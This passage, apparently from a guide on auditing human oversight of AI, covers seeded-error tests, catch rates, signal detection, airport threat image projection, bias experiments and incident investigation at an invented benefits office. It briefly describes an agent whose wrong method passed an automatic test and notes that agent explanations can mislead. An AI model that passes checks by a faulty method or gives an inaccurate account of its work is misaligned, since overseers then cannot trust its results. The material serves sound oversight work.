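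Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that the rate fell because doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused without it.

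There are good reasons to doubt the result, because this was an observational study of two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed places for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have had less time for each. In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. She also notes that the doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was low, so the result may not apply to US doctors, who have a target of 35%.

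Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be because those starting rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most, did not change. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, more than in those without AI in the same months but no more than before AI arrived. That fits either a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, or a change in patients or working conditions that lowered detection in all examinations.

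A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
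|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss in either group once the AI was gone. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect. The doctors also gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

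The two results are compatible because the doctors in Poland worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after people stop using the software. If so, the risk is greatest for people who use AI nearly every day but must occasionally work without it, which describes most overseers.

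### Retraining and rotation

None of these studies tested a schedule for retraining people who review AI output, so an organisation has to choose one and check whether it helps. The colonoscopy findings give some reason to have reviewers regularly work without the system, even though the loss of skill is uncertain. This practice is a small burden compared with discovering during a breakdown that nobody can do the job.

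At the benefits office, each reviewer could write 10 replies a week before looking at the agent's drafts, then compare the two. If each reply takes 10 minutes, this adds 200 minutes a week, or 40 a day, and raises the load from 83% to 89%, just below the office's 90% limit. The comparison exposes errors that a reviewer might accept if she saw the draft first.

To catch rare errors, reviewers need more than practice in writing replies. They need to see errors more often than the agent produces them. In experiments published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, people missed fewer rare targets after short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback. An office could try the same approach at the start of a week with 20 old drafts, half of them wrong. It should label these as training, because reviewers who believe that half of the real drafts are wrong will waste time on good ones.

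Reviewers can rotate between reviewing and ordinary casework, which keeps their knowledge of the rules current and gives them a break from passive checking. They can also rotate between departments, so that more than one person understands housing drafts when the specialist is ill. The Norwegian trial modestly supports the first kind of rotation, since doctors who stopped using AI performed about as well as before, but it does not show how long the break should last.

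Frequent rotation also has drawbacks. A reviewer who changes departments every month may never learn which mistakes the agent tends to make there, and each move takes up a colleague's time. Newcomers also see as few errors as the people they replace, so rotation alone will not keep them alert. The office could move one person at a time, have the newcomer and the previous reviewer work together for the first week, and postpone the next move if the newcomer misses errors that the previous reviewer used to catch.

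## Collecting audit evidence that oversight works

When the benefits office rotates in a new reviewer, it needs to know whether she catches as many errors as her predecessor. Her training certificate and the approval log show only that oversight exists. To test whether it catches errors, auditors must know which drafts were wrong. They can plant known errors, have a second person check the same drafts without seeing the first decision, or find out what later happened to the residents.

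Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off between checklists and empirical tests. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in such different settings. The office can start with the documents, which take an afternoon to read, and move on to tests if the documents are complete. Sometimes the documents make testing unnecessary. For example, if they show that nobody has the power to stop the agent, the office doesn't need to measure how quickly someone would stop it.

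### Why a 2% override rate proves little

Suppose the office's override rate falls from its usual 6% to 2%, or 40 of the 2,000 drafts in a week. At least three different situations would produce that figure, so a manager can't conclude from it alone that the agent has improved.

| Situation | Drafts with errors | Errors caught | Sound drafts rejected | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent, attentive reviewers | 42 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
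| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Accurate agent, reviewers who mostly object to style | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The override rate equals e × c + (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of drafts with errors, c is the catch rate, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of sound drafts that reviewers reject. The office can calculate the override rate from its log, but not e, c or f. Review times are also ambiguous, since a reviewer who approves a draft in 20 seconds may be careless or may have had an easy draft.

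### Planting known errors

To measure the catch rate, someone who knows the benefits rules takes correct drafts and puts one error into each. These seeded drafts then go into the reviewers' normal queue. If the office adds three a day, it has 60 results after 20 working days. The extra drafts take 4.5 minutes a day to review and make up less than 1% of all drafts, so they hardly change how often reviewers see an error.

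Suppose the reviewers catch 48 of the 60, which is 80%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the office should report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of errors and z = 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 60, this is (0.832 ± 0.106) ÷ 1.064, or about 68% to 88%.

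The office then gives the agent access to payment records and repeats the test with 60 new errors. The reviewers catch 33, or 55%, with a 95% range of about 42% to 67%. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall of 25 percentage points, which has a 95% range of roughly 9 to 41 points. But the new errors might be harder to spot, so the second set should include enough errors of the earlier kinds to show whether the reviewers have got worse at catching those.

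An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one kind of error. The 48 catches might consist of 19 out of 20 outdated rules, 18 out of 20 wrong sums, and only 11 out of 20 replies that contain another resident's details. The office would then have good protection against the first two kinds of error but poor protection against privacy breaches. With only 20 cases, the true catch rate for privacy breaches could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, a wide range but still low enough to act on.

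The same caution applies to individuals. If each of the two reviewers sees 30 of the errors and one catches 24, her range is about 63% to 90%. One round of testing is therefore a poor basis for ranking the two.

The result also depends on which errors the office chooses. It should base them on the agent's real mistakes, such as those in past corrections and complaints, and make them equally hard to spot. Absurd errors raise the catch rate but give little evidence that real mistakes would be caught. Even a realistic set leaves out kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet, so the office needs other methods as well.

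### Second reviewers and later outcomes

In a blind second review, another person judges real drafts without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose both read the same 500 drafts. The first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 16 of the second's 20, so she catches about 80% of errors. If her 24 errors are 80% of the total, the drafts contain about 30. Together the reviewers found 28 different errors, so both missed about 2.

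This estimate assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If both learned the rules from the same outdated manual, they will miss the same errors and the estimate will be too optimistic. An outside specialist makes a better second reviewer but costs more.

Following up outcomes can reveal errors that nobody could see in the draft. The office could contact 100 randomly chosen residents one month after replying to them, and check whether they applied for the right benefit and what the office decided. Complaints and successful appeals are easier to collect, but they come only from people who realised that something was wrong and had the energy to object. Outcomes also take time to emerge, so a fault may have affected a month of replies before the office learns of it.

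### How many clean cases are enough

If a check of n randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. The check of 300 housing drafts found none, so an error rate above 1% was unlikely. The 3/n limit is the approximate solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 when the error rate p is small.

| Clean cases | Error rate probably below | Possible wrong replies in 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
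| 60 | 5% | 20 |
| 300 | 1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Even after a clean sample of 60, up to 20 wrong replies a day could still be going out. The rule also assumes that the person checking finds every error. If she finds only 80%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8n), so 300 clean cases support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. The cases must also be a random sample, because 300 drafts from a quiet week in August are weak evidence of the error rate in the week when benefit rates change.

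### Telling poor judgment from a high threshold

A low catch rate can have two different causes, which signal detection theory separates. The theory assumes that each draft gives the reviewer some degree of doubt, and that flawed drafts cause more doubt on average than sound ones, though the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is low, good and bad work seem much alike to the reviewer. The criterion, c, is the amount of doubt at which she rejects a draft, so a high c means that she needs strong evidence before she objects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses both measures.

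Auditors calculate d′ by converting the catch rate and the false alarm rate to standard normal scores, then subtracting the false alarm score from the catch score. They can measure false alarms by mixing in drafts they know to be sound.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80% | 55% |
| Sound drafts rejected | 5% | 1% |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−1.64) = 2.49 | 0.13 − (−2.33) = 2.45 |
| c (higher means slower to reject) | 0.40 | 1.10 |

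Group B catches far fewer errors but is about as good at telling flawed drafts from sound ones. Its members reject a draft only when they are nearly certain. They might have a speed target, or a manager who questions every rejection, so a course on benefits law would probably help them less than changing their instructions or incentives. If Group B caught 55% of errors with 5% false alarms, its d′ would be only 1.77, and its reviewers would need training, more time or better information.

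If 20 of the 400 daily drafts contain errors, Group A catches 16 of them and rejects 19 sound drafts, while Group B catches 11 and rejects about 4 sound drafts. If Group B adopted Group A's threshold, it would catch 5 more errors a day but reject about 15 more sound drafts. At 5 minutes each, these roughly 20 extra rejections would take about 100 of the reviewers' 120 spare minutes. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 5 errors would do.

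The calculation assumes that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for flawed and sound drafts. It also needs a lot of data. With 60 seeded errors and 300 sound drafts in each group, the difference between the two values of d′ is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction, so the office can detect only a large loss of judgment.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to overseers who look for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that tests of accuracy or of agreement with the AI can miss a shift in people's threshold. Recommendations from an AI changed that threshold, whereas people whose AI helped them examine hypotheses kept about the same threshold as people with no AI. *Beyond Accuracy*, which is about language models that oversee other models, argues that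 a longer record of the work gives such an overseer more claims to verify and so makes it more likely to reject correct work. An office that uses software for a first check should therefore measure false alarms at that stage too.

False alarms also matter because a reviewer who changes sound drafts can introduce new errors, which a catch rate doesn't count. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as synergy, in which people correct the AI's errors and leave its good work alone.

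Once auditors know which measure has fallen, they can look for the reason. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists power, access to the facts, self-control and fitting intentions as conditions for effective oversight. Missing facts would tend to lower d′, and a reviewer with a strong reason to approve would tend to have a high threshold. Tiredness, a failure of self-control, could affect both.

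### Fictional threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that contains one. The software then notifies the security officer that the threat was a test, whether she reported it or missed it. This lets the airport measure officers' performance during real work and gives them practice with objects they might otherwise never see.

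The results have been useful, with conditions. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that airports should combine a lot of data before judging an individual officer. They also recommended using a large, representative library of images and adjusting for difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is harder to find than a gun seen from the side. In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used projection data from an airport to study fatigue and found that detection declined during a shift when bags came through quickly, which an approval log could not have shown.

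One weakness is that the test images can be unrealistic. In a 2022 study by Robin Riz à Porta and colleagues, officers rated a representative sample of the images. They saw visual flaws in 24% and unrealistic situations in 26%, and 34% had at least one of these problems. An officer may learn to recognise the flaws instead of the threats, which would raise her score without making passengers safer. A benefits reviewer could likewise learn to recognise seeded drafts by their timing if they always arrive at nine in the morning.

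Tests can also disrupt the work they are meant to protect. The US Government Accountability Office reported that American airports switched off the system that showed test images to security officers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because officers might mistake a test image for a real threat and cause delays or panic. When the authorities began to restart the system in 2003, they had expanded its library from about 200 images to about 2,400. In April 2006, Atlanta's airport evacuated its security area after the software failed to tell an officer that a suspicious image was a test.

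Finally, image projection tests only one step. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests involved body scanners and searches as well as X-ray images, so the two results are not comparable. But they show why a good score at spotting threats on a screen does not prove that the whole checkpoint works. Similarly, when a reviewer catches a seeded error and clicks "reject", the office still has to confirm that the reply does not go out.

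### The ethics of testing staff covertly

A test loses much of its value if reviewers know which drafts are fake. But secret tests can damage trust, and reviewers who feel management is trying to trap them may hide their real mistakes. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested whether its employees would fall for fraudulent messages by sending them an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. The company apologised after the press reported the test.

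The best compromise is to tell staff that tests take place, why, and what happens to the results, but not when the tests will happen. Airport officers work under this arrangement. Telling staff also matters legally, because the UK Information Commissioner's Office's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers limits covert monitoring to exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. Under EU data protection law, a named reviewer's test results are personal data, so the organisation needs a lawful reason to collect them and a date for deleting them.

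The office can reduce the remaining harm with some further rules:

- It agrees the method with staff representatives before the first test.
- The software blocks every seeded draft after the decision, so that none can reach a resident even if a reviewer approves it.
- Reviewers learn the result the same day, while they still remember the draft.
- The first use of results is to change workloads, screens or instructions. A manager may discuss a persistent pattern with one reviewer, but a single miss never leads to discipline.
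- Tests pause when reviewers are short-staffed, unless the office has announced that it wants to measure performance under those conditions.

A serious objection to the fourth rule is that it seems wrong to protect a reviewer from consequences if she approves everything without reading it, because residents suffer. The office can set a limit in advance, for example that a reviewer who catches fewer than half of 60 errors over two rounds stops reviewing until she has retrained.

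### Experiments with biased and wrong advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system, and published its report in January 2025. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the method. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality and a "fair" AI that did not.

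They then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals favoured women and Germans when deciding without AI. They followed a fair AI and a generic AI equally often. With the fair AI, their preference for women disappeared but their preference for Germans did not. The generic AI favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals' choices turned against women and Italians when they used it. The study concludes that human oversight alone is not enough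 to prevent discrimination.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the AI, and note that most participants would have earned more by following either system throughout. The overrides partly favoured the people they already preferred, so a high override rate is no better proof of good oversight than a low one.

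The tasks were artificial, and choosing someone to add up numbers differs from hiring a colleague, but the result gives auditors a reason to examine overrides as well as approvals. The benefits office could mix 100 pairs of test drafts into reviewers' work over several months, with each pair identical except for the resident's name and nationality, and compare how often reviewers change each version. Participants in the study also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

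A University of Washington experiment published later in 2025 found people much more compliant with AI advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 participants each picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. Participants chose first without AI, then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They followed the AI's racial preference in up to 90% of cases. When they took a test of their unconscious associations beforehand, the bias fell by 13%.

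Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. In the Washington study, the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. The European professionals could see differences in income, education and interview scores, and money depended on their choice. An organisation can't apply either experiment's catch rate to its own staff.

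*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. In the first, giving people arguments for both possible answers helped them when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, after searching the internet to check them. A reviewer who "looked it up" has therefore not necessarily checked the answer, because she may have searched for the rule that the agent cited and stopped when she found it.

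### Green's argument and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them, and that the policies cause harm as a result.

The second part of the argument is that a weak oversight rule can be worse than none. Suppose a government agency wants to use an algorithm whose errors or unfairness would normally count against using it. The policy allows the algorithm as long as a person reviews its output, but the reviewer cannot reliably correct that output, so the errors or unfairness remain. The agency can now say that a person was in charge, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Without the rule, the agency might have had to give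 up the algorithm.

Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight, which would shift the burden of proof from an algorithm's critics to the agency that wants to use it. The agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. This justification must then pass a democratic public review before the agency can adopt the system.

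The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research results mixed. Training and confidence scores sometimes help overseers, and for certain tasks people do better when they must choose from a set of answers proposed by the system. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Their result supports Green where the AI is the stronger partner, but where people were stronger, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

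Another reply is that public reviewers and agency officials can fail too, because they may lack the expertise to judge an algorithm or have political reasons to approve it. Approval before adoption also does not cover the model that the supplier installs a year later. Some facts appear only in individual cases, such as a letter explaining why a form was late, so an institution cannot replace the person who reads those cases.

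These replies limit Green's argument but don't refute its main point, that an agency claiming a reviewer will catch errors ought to show that she does. One way to show this is a seeded-error test. This is harder for a new system, because the agency has no real errors to copy. It could first run the system alongside its existing process and use the errors from that trial.

### Right answers from the wrong method

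AI agents can pass a test with a faulty method, a difficulty that Green's survey predates. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh studied scientists who test agents in a computational biology laboratory. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the problem only by going through the agent's steps.

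The same thing could happen at the benefits office. Suppose the agent uses last year's income limit for a resident whose income is far below both the old and new limits. The reply is correct, and a reviewer who checks only the answer will approve it. If the next resident's income falls between the two limits, she will get the wrong answer. An audit should therefore include some seeded drafts that give a correct answer but use an outdated source.

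Checking how a system reached its answer takes much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read the log, compared with the minute and a half she has for a benefits draft. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

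A well-chosen cue is a better shortcut. One scientist looked at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look plausible when every label was off by one video frame, an error that could occur when an agent moved data between two programming languages that number their entries differently. If the benefits office shows reviewers the date of each source as a cue, it should also test which errors they miss when relying on it.

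Passi and Singh divide effective oversight of agents into knowledge, observation, control and intervention, and argue that the first three make intervention possible. In the products they observed, builders tended to add approval prompts and pause buttons but neglect what users needed in order to know when to use them.

The report advises deployers to sign contracts that give them access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, including faulty methods as well as security breaches, and name who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or order it to repeat the work. The report is based on fieldwork and interviews and does not measure whether these steps raise the catch rate, but the kinds of failure it identifies are useful to auditors.

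### Two public audits in Australia

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on how the Australian Taxation Office governs its use of AI. Its auditors examined policies, responsibilities, how staff developed models, and the monitoring of models in use. They judged the arrangements partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models of its own in operation in May 2024 and had not completed its own data ethics assessments for 74% of them. It agreed to all seven recommendations. The auditors mainly checked whether controls existed. Completing the missing assessments would close a gap, but it would not show how often tax officers notice a wrong result.

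The Commonwealth Ombudsman came closer to testing what oversight achieved in his August 2025 report on software that cancelled unemployed people's benefits when they did not meet their obligations. In April 2022, the law changed to give officials discretion over whether to cancel, so that they could consider a person's circumstances, but the government did not change the software to match. By July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments without anyone exercising that discretion. The Ombudsman compared what officials should have done under the law with what had happened in actual cases. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the usual sense, but the same method would work for AI. The employment department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, and the agencies accepted his recommendations.

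Neither investigation measured a catch rate. The second suggests a low-effort test that auditors could run before seeding any errors. They could pick some completed cases and look for proof that a person made the decision the rule assigns to them.

### Decision rules fixed before the audit

A manager with a long backlog may find good reasons to accept a catch rate of 55% once she has seen it. The office should therefore write down beforehand what each finding will change, and have someone other than the reviewers' manager sign the document. It also has to choose limits that a group is unlikely to cross by chance. Suppose it accepts 45 or more catches out of 60, acts at once on 35 or fewer, and tests again if the result is in between. A group with a true catch rate of 80% would score 35 or below less than once in 500 tests, and a group with a true rate of 55% would reach 45 about as rarely.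 A group with a true rate of 70% would usually need another test.

The limits in the table are examples for the invented office, and an organisation whose errors do more harm should set stricter ones. The first audit, with 48 catches out of 60, passes the overall test but still leads to a change, because reviewers caught only 11 of the 20 replies that contained another resident's details. After a good result, the office keeps the requirement as it is, because reducing checks needs stronger evidence than keeping them.

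| Finding | Change in the requirement |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 45 or more of 60 seeded errors | Keep the requirement and repeat the test in three months. |
| They catch 36 to 44 | Plant 60 more within a month. Keep the requirement only if they catch at least 84 of the 120. |
| They catch 35 or fewer | Staff write the affected replies themselves until a new test reaches 45. |
| They catch fewer than 15 of 20 errors of one serious type | Add a specific check for that type, by software if possible, and have a second person approve the drafts concerned. |
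| The catch rate falls below 45 of 60, but d′ is within 0.7 of its last value | Tell reviewers to reject when in doubt, remove speed targets, and allow time for the extra rejections. |
| d′ falls by more than 0.7 | Show reviewers the missing information, retrain them, or give them more time for each draft. |
| A blind second review of 300 approved replies finds 1 or 2 serious errors | Review another 300 before deciding. |
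| The same review finds 3 or more | Reassess the whole requirement. |
| Reviewers change drafts for one nationality clearly more often than identical drafts for another | Require a written reason for each override and have a second person check a sample of them. |
| Reviewers miss more than 5 of 20 drafts with a correct answer and an outdated source | Add the source to what people must check, and display its date beside the draft. |
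| A reviewer rejects a draft and the reply still goes out | Stop the agent from sending replies until a test shows that rejection works. |
| The log does not show what information the reviewer had | Change the record, and allow no reduction in checks until the office has repeated the audit. |

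## Turning incidents into changes in oversight

An incident can reveal a fault that nobody thought to plant in a seeded test. The first step is to contain the problem, which at the benefits office might mean stopping the agent, holding payments and helping the resident. The office then has to find out whether its oversight requirement had a gap or whether something kept people from following a sound requirement.

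### After containment

Suppose the invented office has let its agent update residents' records as well as draft replies. When a reviewer approves a reply, the software also saves any change the agent has prepared. A forged letter arrives in a resident's name, asking the office to pay her benefit into a new bank account. The agent prepares the change and drafts a reply confirming it. The reviewer's screen shows only the reply, which she approves. The next payment of €640 goes to the forger. The office finds out three weeks later, when the resident calls because she can't pay her rent.

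Staff begin by preserving records, because software may overwrite its logs and a hasty repair can destroy evidence. They copy the letter, the agent's log, the draft and the approval entry. They also note which versions of the model, its settings and the oversight requirement were in use that day, and how many drafts were waiting. They need a picture of the screen as the reviewer saw it, which a log rarely contains. The reviewer writes down what she remembers before hearing anyone else's explanation.

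Next, someone classifies the event by its type, the harm it caused, the harm it could plausibly have caused, and any legal deadline for reporting it. Actual and possible harm need separate entries. This forger took €640, but the same letter could have worked for dozens of residents.

The office then asks whether following the requirement perfectly would have prevented the incident. In this case it would not have. The reviewer had to check the text of the draft, and that text accurately described what the agent was about to do, so the requirement itself has a gap.

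If the answer is yes, the office looks at workload, skill, authority and compliance. Suppose the rule had required reviewers to confirm each change of bank details with the resident, and the reviewer had not. She may have had 130 drafts waiting, or not known how to confirm a change. Her manager may have told staff never to delay a payment. The problem is compliance only if she had the time, knowledge and authority to make the check and still skipped it.

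"Perfectly" has to mean as well as a competent person could do with the time and information the office gave her. Otherwise almost every answer would be yes, since we can always imagine a reviewer who investigates every letter. *It's time to step it up*, an article on investigations in health care, describes teams that focus on the first cause they find, such as a failure to follow a procedure, and collect evidence only through interviews and meetings. An investigator who stopped at "the reviewer approved a forged request" would also be focusing on the first cause found.

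### Locating the failure

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. They wrote the list for people who design oversight, but an investigator can also use it to find where oversight failed.

| Precondition | What the office finds | What a failure here would call for |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | It was not. The change to the record did not appear on the reviewer's screen. | A different screen, or access to another source |
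| The overseer notices it | Unknown, because there was nothing to notice. | A clearer display, fewer distractions, more time |
| The overseer understands it | Unknown. | Training, clearer standards, feedback on past decisions |
| The overseer is able to act | Only partly. She could reject the whole draft, but not the record change alone. | More authority, skill or support |
| The intervention is feasible | Yes before approval. Three weeks later, the money was probably gone. | An earlier check, or a delay before the action takes effect |

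The last two preconditions cover more than formal permission. Gaube and colleagues also count an overseer's willingness, and her coordination with others who share the job, as part of her ability to act. Whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on its effort and cost. A reviewer with the authority to reject a draft probably won't have time to do it if she must fill in a two-page form.

A failure at one precondition can hide a failure at the next. Suppose the office only adds the record change to the screen. The reviewer now sees a letter asking for a new account and a change that enters that account. She approves because the two match. She has the information and notices it, but nothing she sees shows that the letter is forged. Before adopting a remedy, the office should ask, as it did with the old rule, whether the remedy would have prevented this incident if everyone had followed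 it perfectly.

### From the forged letter to a new requirement

The reviewer needed to know whether the resident had asked for the change, and the letter could not tell her. The office therefore needs a source that the forger does not control. It writes a new requirement for changes of bank details:

- **What people check:** whether the resident asked for the change. This is separate from checking the reply.
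- **When:** before the change takes effect. The agent can prepare the change but can no longer save it.
- **Who:** either of the two reviewers.
- **With what information:** the letter, the old and new accounts, and a phone number that has been on file for at least 60 days.
- **In what time:** 5 minutes on average, including calls that nobody answers.
- **With what authority:** the reviewer may refuse the change and hold the next payment until the office has reached the resident.
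- **What record:** the number called, the time, the answer and the reviewer's name.

The 60-day limit exists because the agent can also update phone numbers, so a forger could replace the number with one letter and the account with a second. Residents with no older number on file can confirm the change in person.

If the office receives 8 such requests a day, the calls take 40 minutes and the reviewers' work rises from 600 to 640 minutes. That is 89% of their time, just below the 90% limit. The office could not make the same call for all 400 drafts, because that would take more than 33 hours a day.

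Once the responsible manager has approved the rule, staff turn the incident into a seeded test. They write 20 forged requests modelled on the real letter and 20 legitimate ones, all for fictional residents whose phones a colleague answers. Before running the full test, they try a few of the forgeries on people using a copy of the old screen. If those people catch them easily, the forgeries do not reproduce the incident and staff need to write harder ones.

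Under the new rule, the office measures whether the reviewers make the call, whether they use the old number, and whether the change stays blocked after they refuse it. It uses the honest requests to see how many residents would have to wait for money they are owed. Even if the reviewers stop all 20 forgeries, their true failure rate could be as high as about 15%, so the office also has the software notify the resident at their old contact details and hold the first payment to any new account for three days.

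### New types of incident and near misses

An incident is probably a new type if nobody can name the part of the requirement that was meant to catch it. Familiar labels can hide this. A clerk might file the forged letter under "wrong information in a reply", which the office usually handles by correcting its guidance pages and asking for closer reading, but neither would have stopped the forger. The office should open a new category when the usual remedies for an existing one would not have prevented the incident. Someone should also read the entries under "other" each month, since two similar cases may be the start of a pattern.

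Naming a new type allows the office to search for earlier cases. If the agent has handled 8 changes of bank details a day for 60 working days, there are 480 to check, which takes 40 hours at 5 minutes each. The office can start with accounts that receive money for more than one resident, then work through the rest. It won't know whether the €640 was its first loss until it has finished checking.

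A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a reviewer notices that a letter misspells the resident's own name, calls her, and learns that the letter is forged. The office should ask what prevented the harm. If a planned check did, the event is some evidence that the check works. If the office was just lucky that the forger misspelled the name, it has the same gap as before and should treat the event like an incident. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) write in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* that near misses in hospitals are highly informative and predictive of later events, but are often not evaluated.

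Near misses can also help estimate how many incidents have gone unseen. If reviewers catch a share c of forgeries and have caught k of them, they have probably missed about k × (1 − c) ÷ c. If they caught four in three months, they probably missed about one at a catch rate of 80%, or about three at 55%. The catch rate has to be measured in a test that includes forgeries.

People have to feel safe before they will report a mistake that nobody else noticed. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. The US aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The benefits office could similarly let reviewers report to someone other than their manager. If reports then rise from 2 a month to 10, the work may have become more dangerous, or staff may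 have begun to trust the reporting system, so the number alone is a poor measure of safety.

### The ranking of remedies

Safety specialists rank remedies by how much they depend on people behaving perfectly. Kellogg and colleagues give the general form of the ranking. The most effective remedy is to redesign the work so that the hazard disappears, the next is to put a guard between people and the hazard, and the weakest is to warn them about it. Training and reminders are also near the bottom. For the forged letter, the options would look like this:

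| Remedy | Example at the benefits office | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The agent loses its access to bank details, and residents change them through a secure login. | A login that forgers cannot use |
| Guard against it | Software blocks the change until a reviewer confirms it through an old phone number. | A reviewer making the call. If she forgets, the change stays blocked. |
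| Warn | A red banner says that the agent has prepared a change of bank details. | A reviewer reading the banner and somehow recognising the forgery |
| Remind | An email asks reviewers to watch out for forged letters. | Reviewers remembering the email weeks later |

Investigations often produce the weaker kinds of remedy. Kellogg and colleagues studied 302 root cause analyses (structured investigations of serious events) from a 750-bed US teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Investigators proposed remedies in 106 of them. The most common remedies were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). The paper gives the total as 731 in its abstract and 499 in its results. The lower figure fits the reported average of 4.7 remedies per investigation.

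In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the policy for counting sponges was effective as written, identified human error as a factor, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. They had in effect answered yes to the question about perfect compliance, but did not investigate why the count had gone wrong. Surgeons kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital investigated every case.

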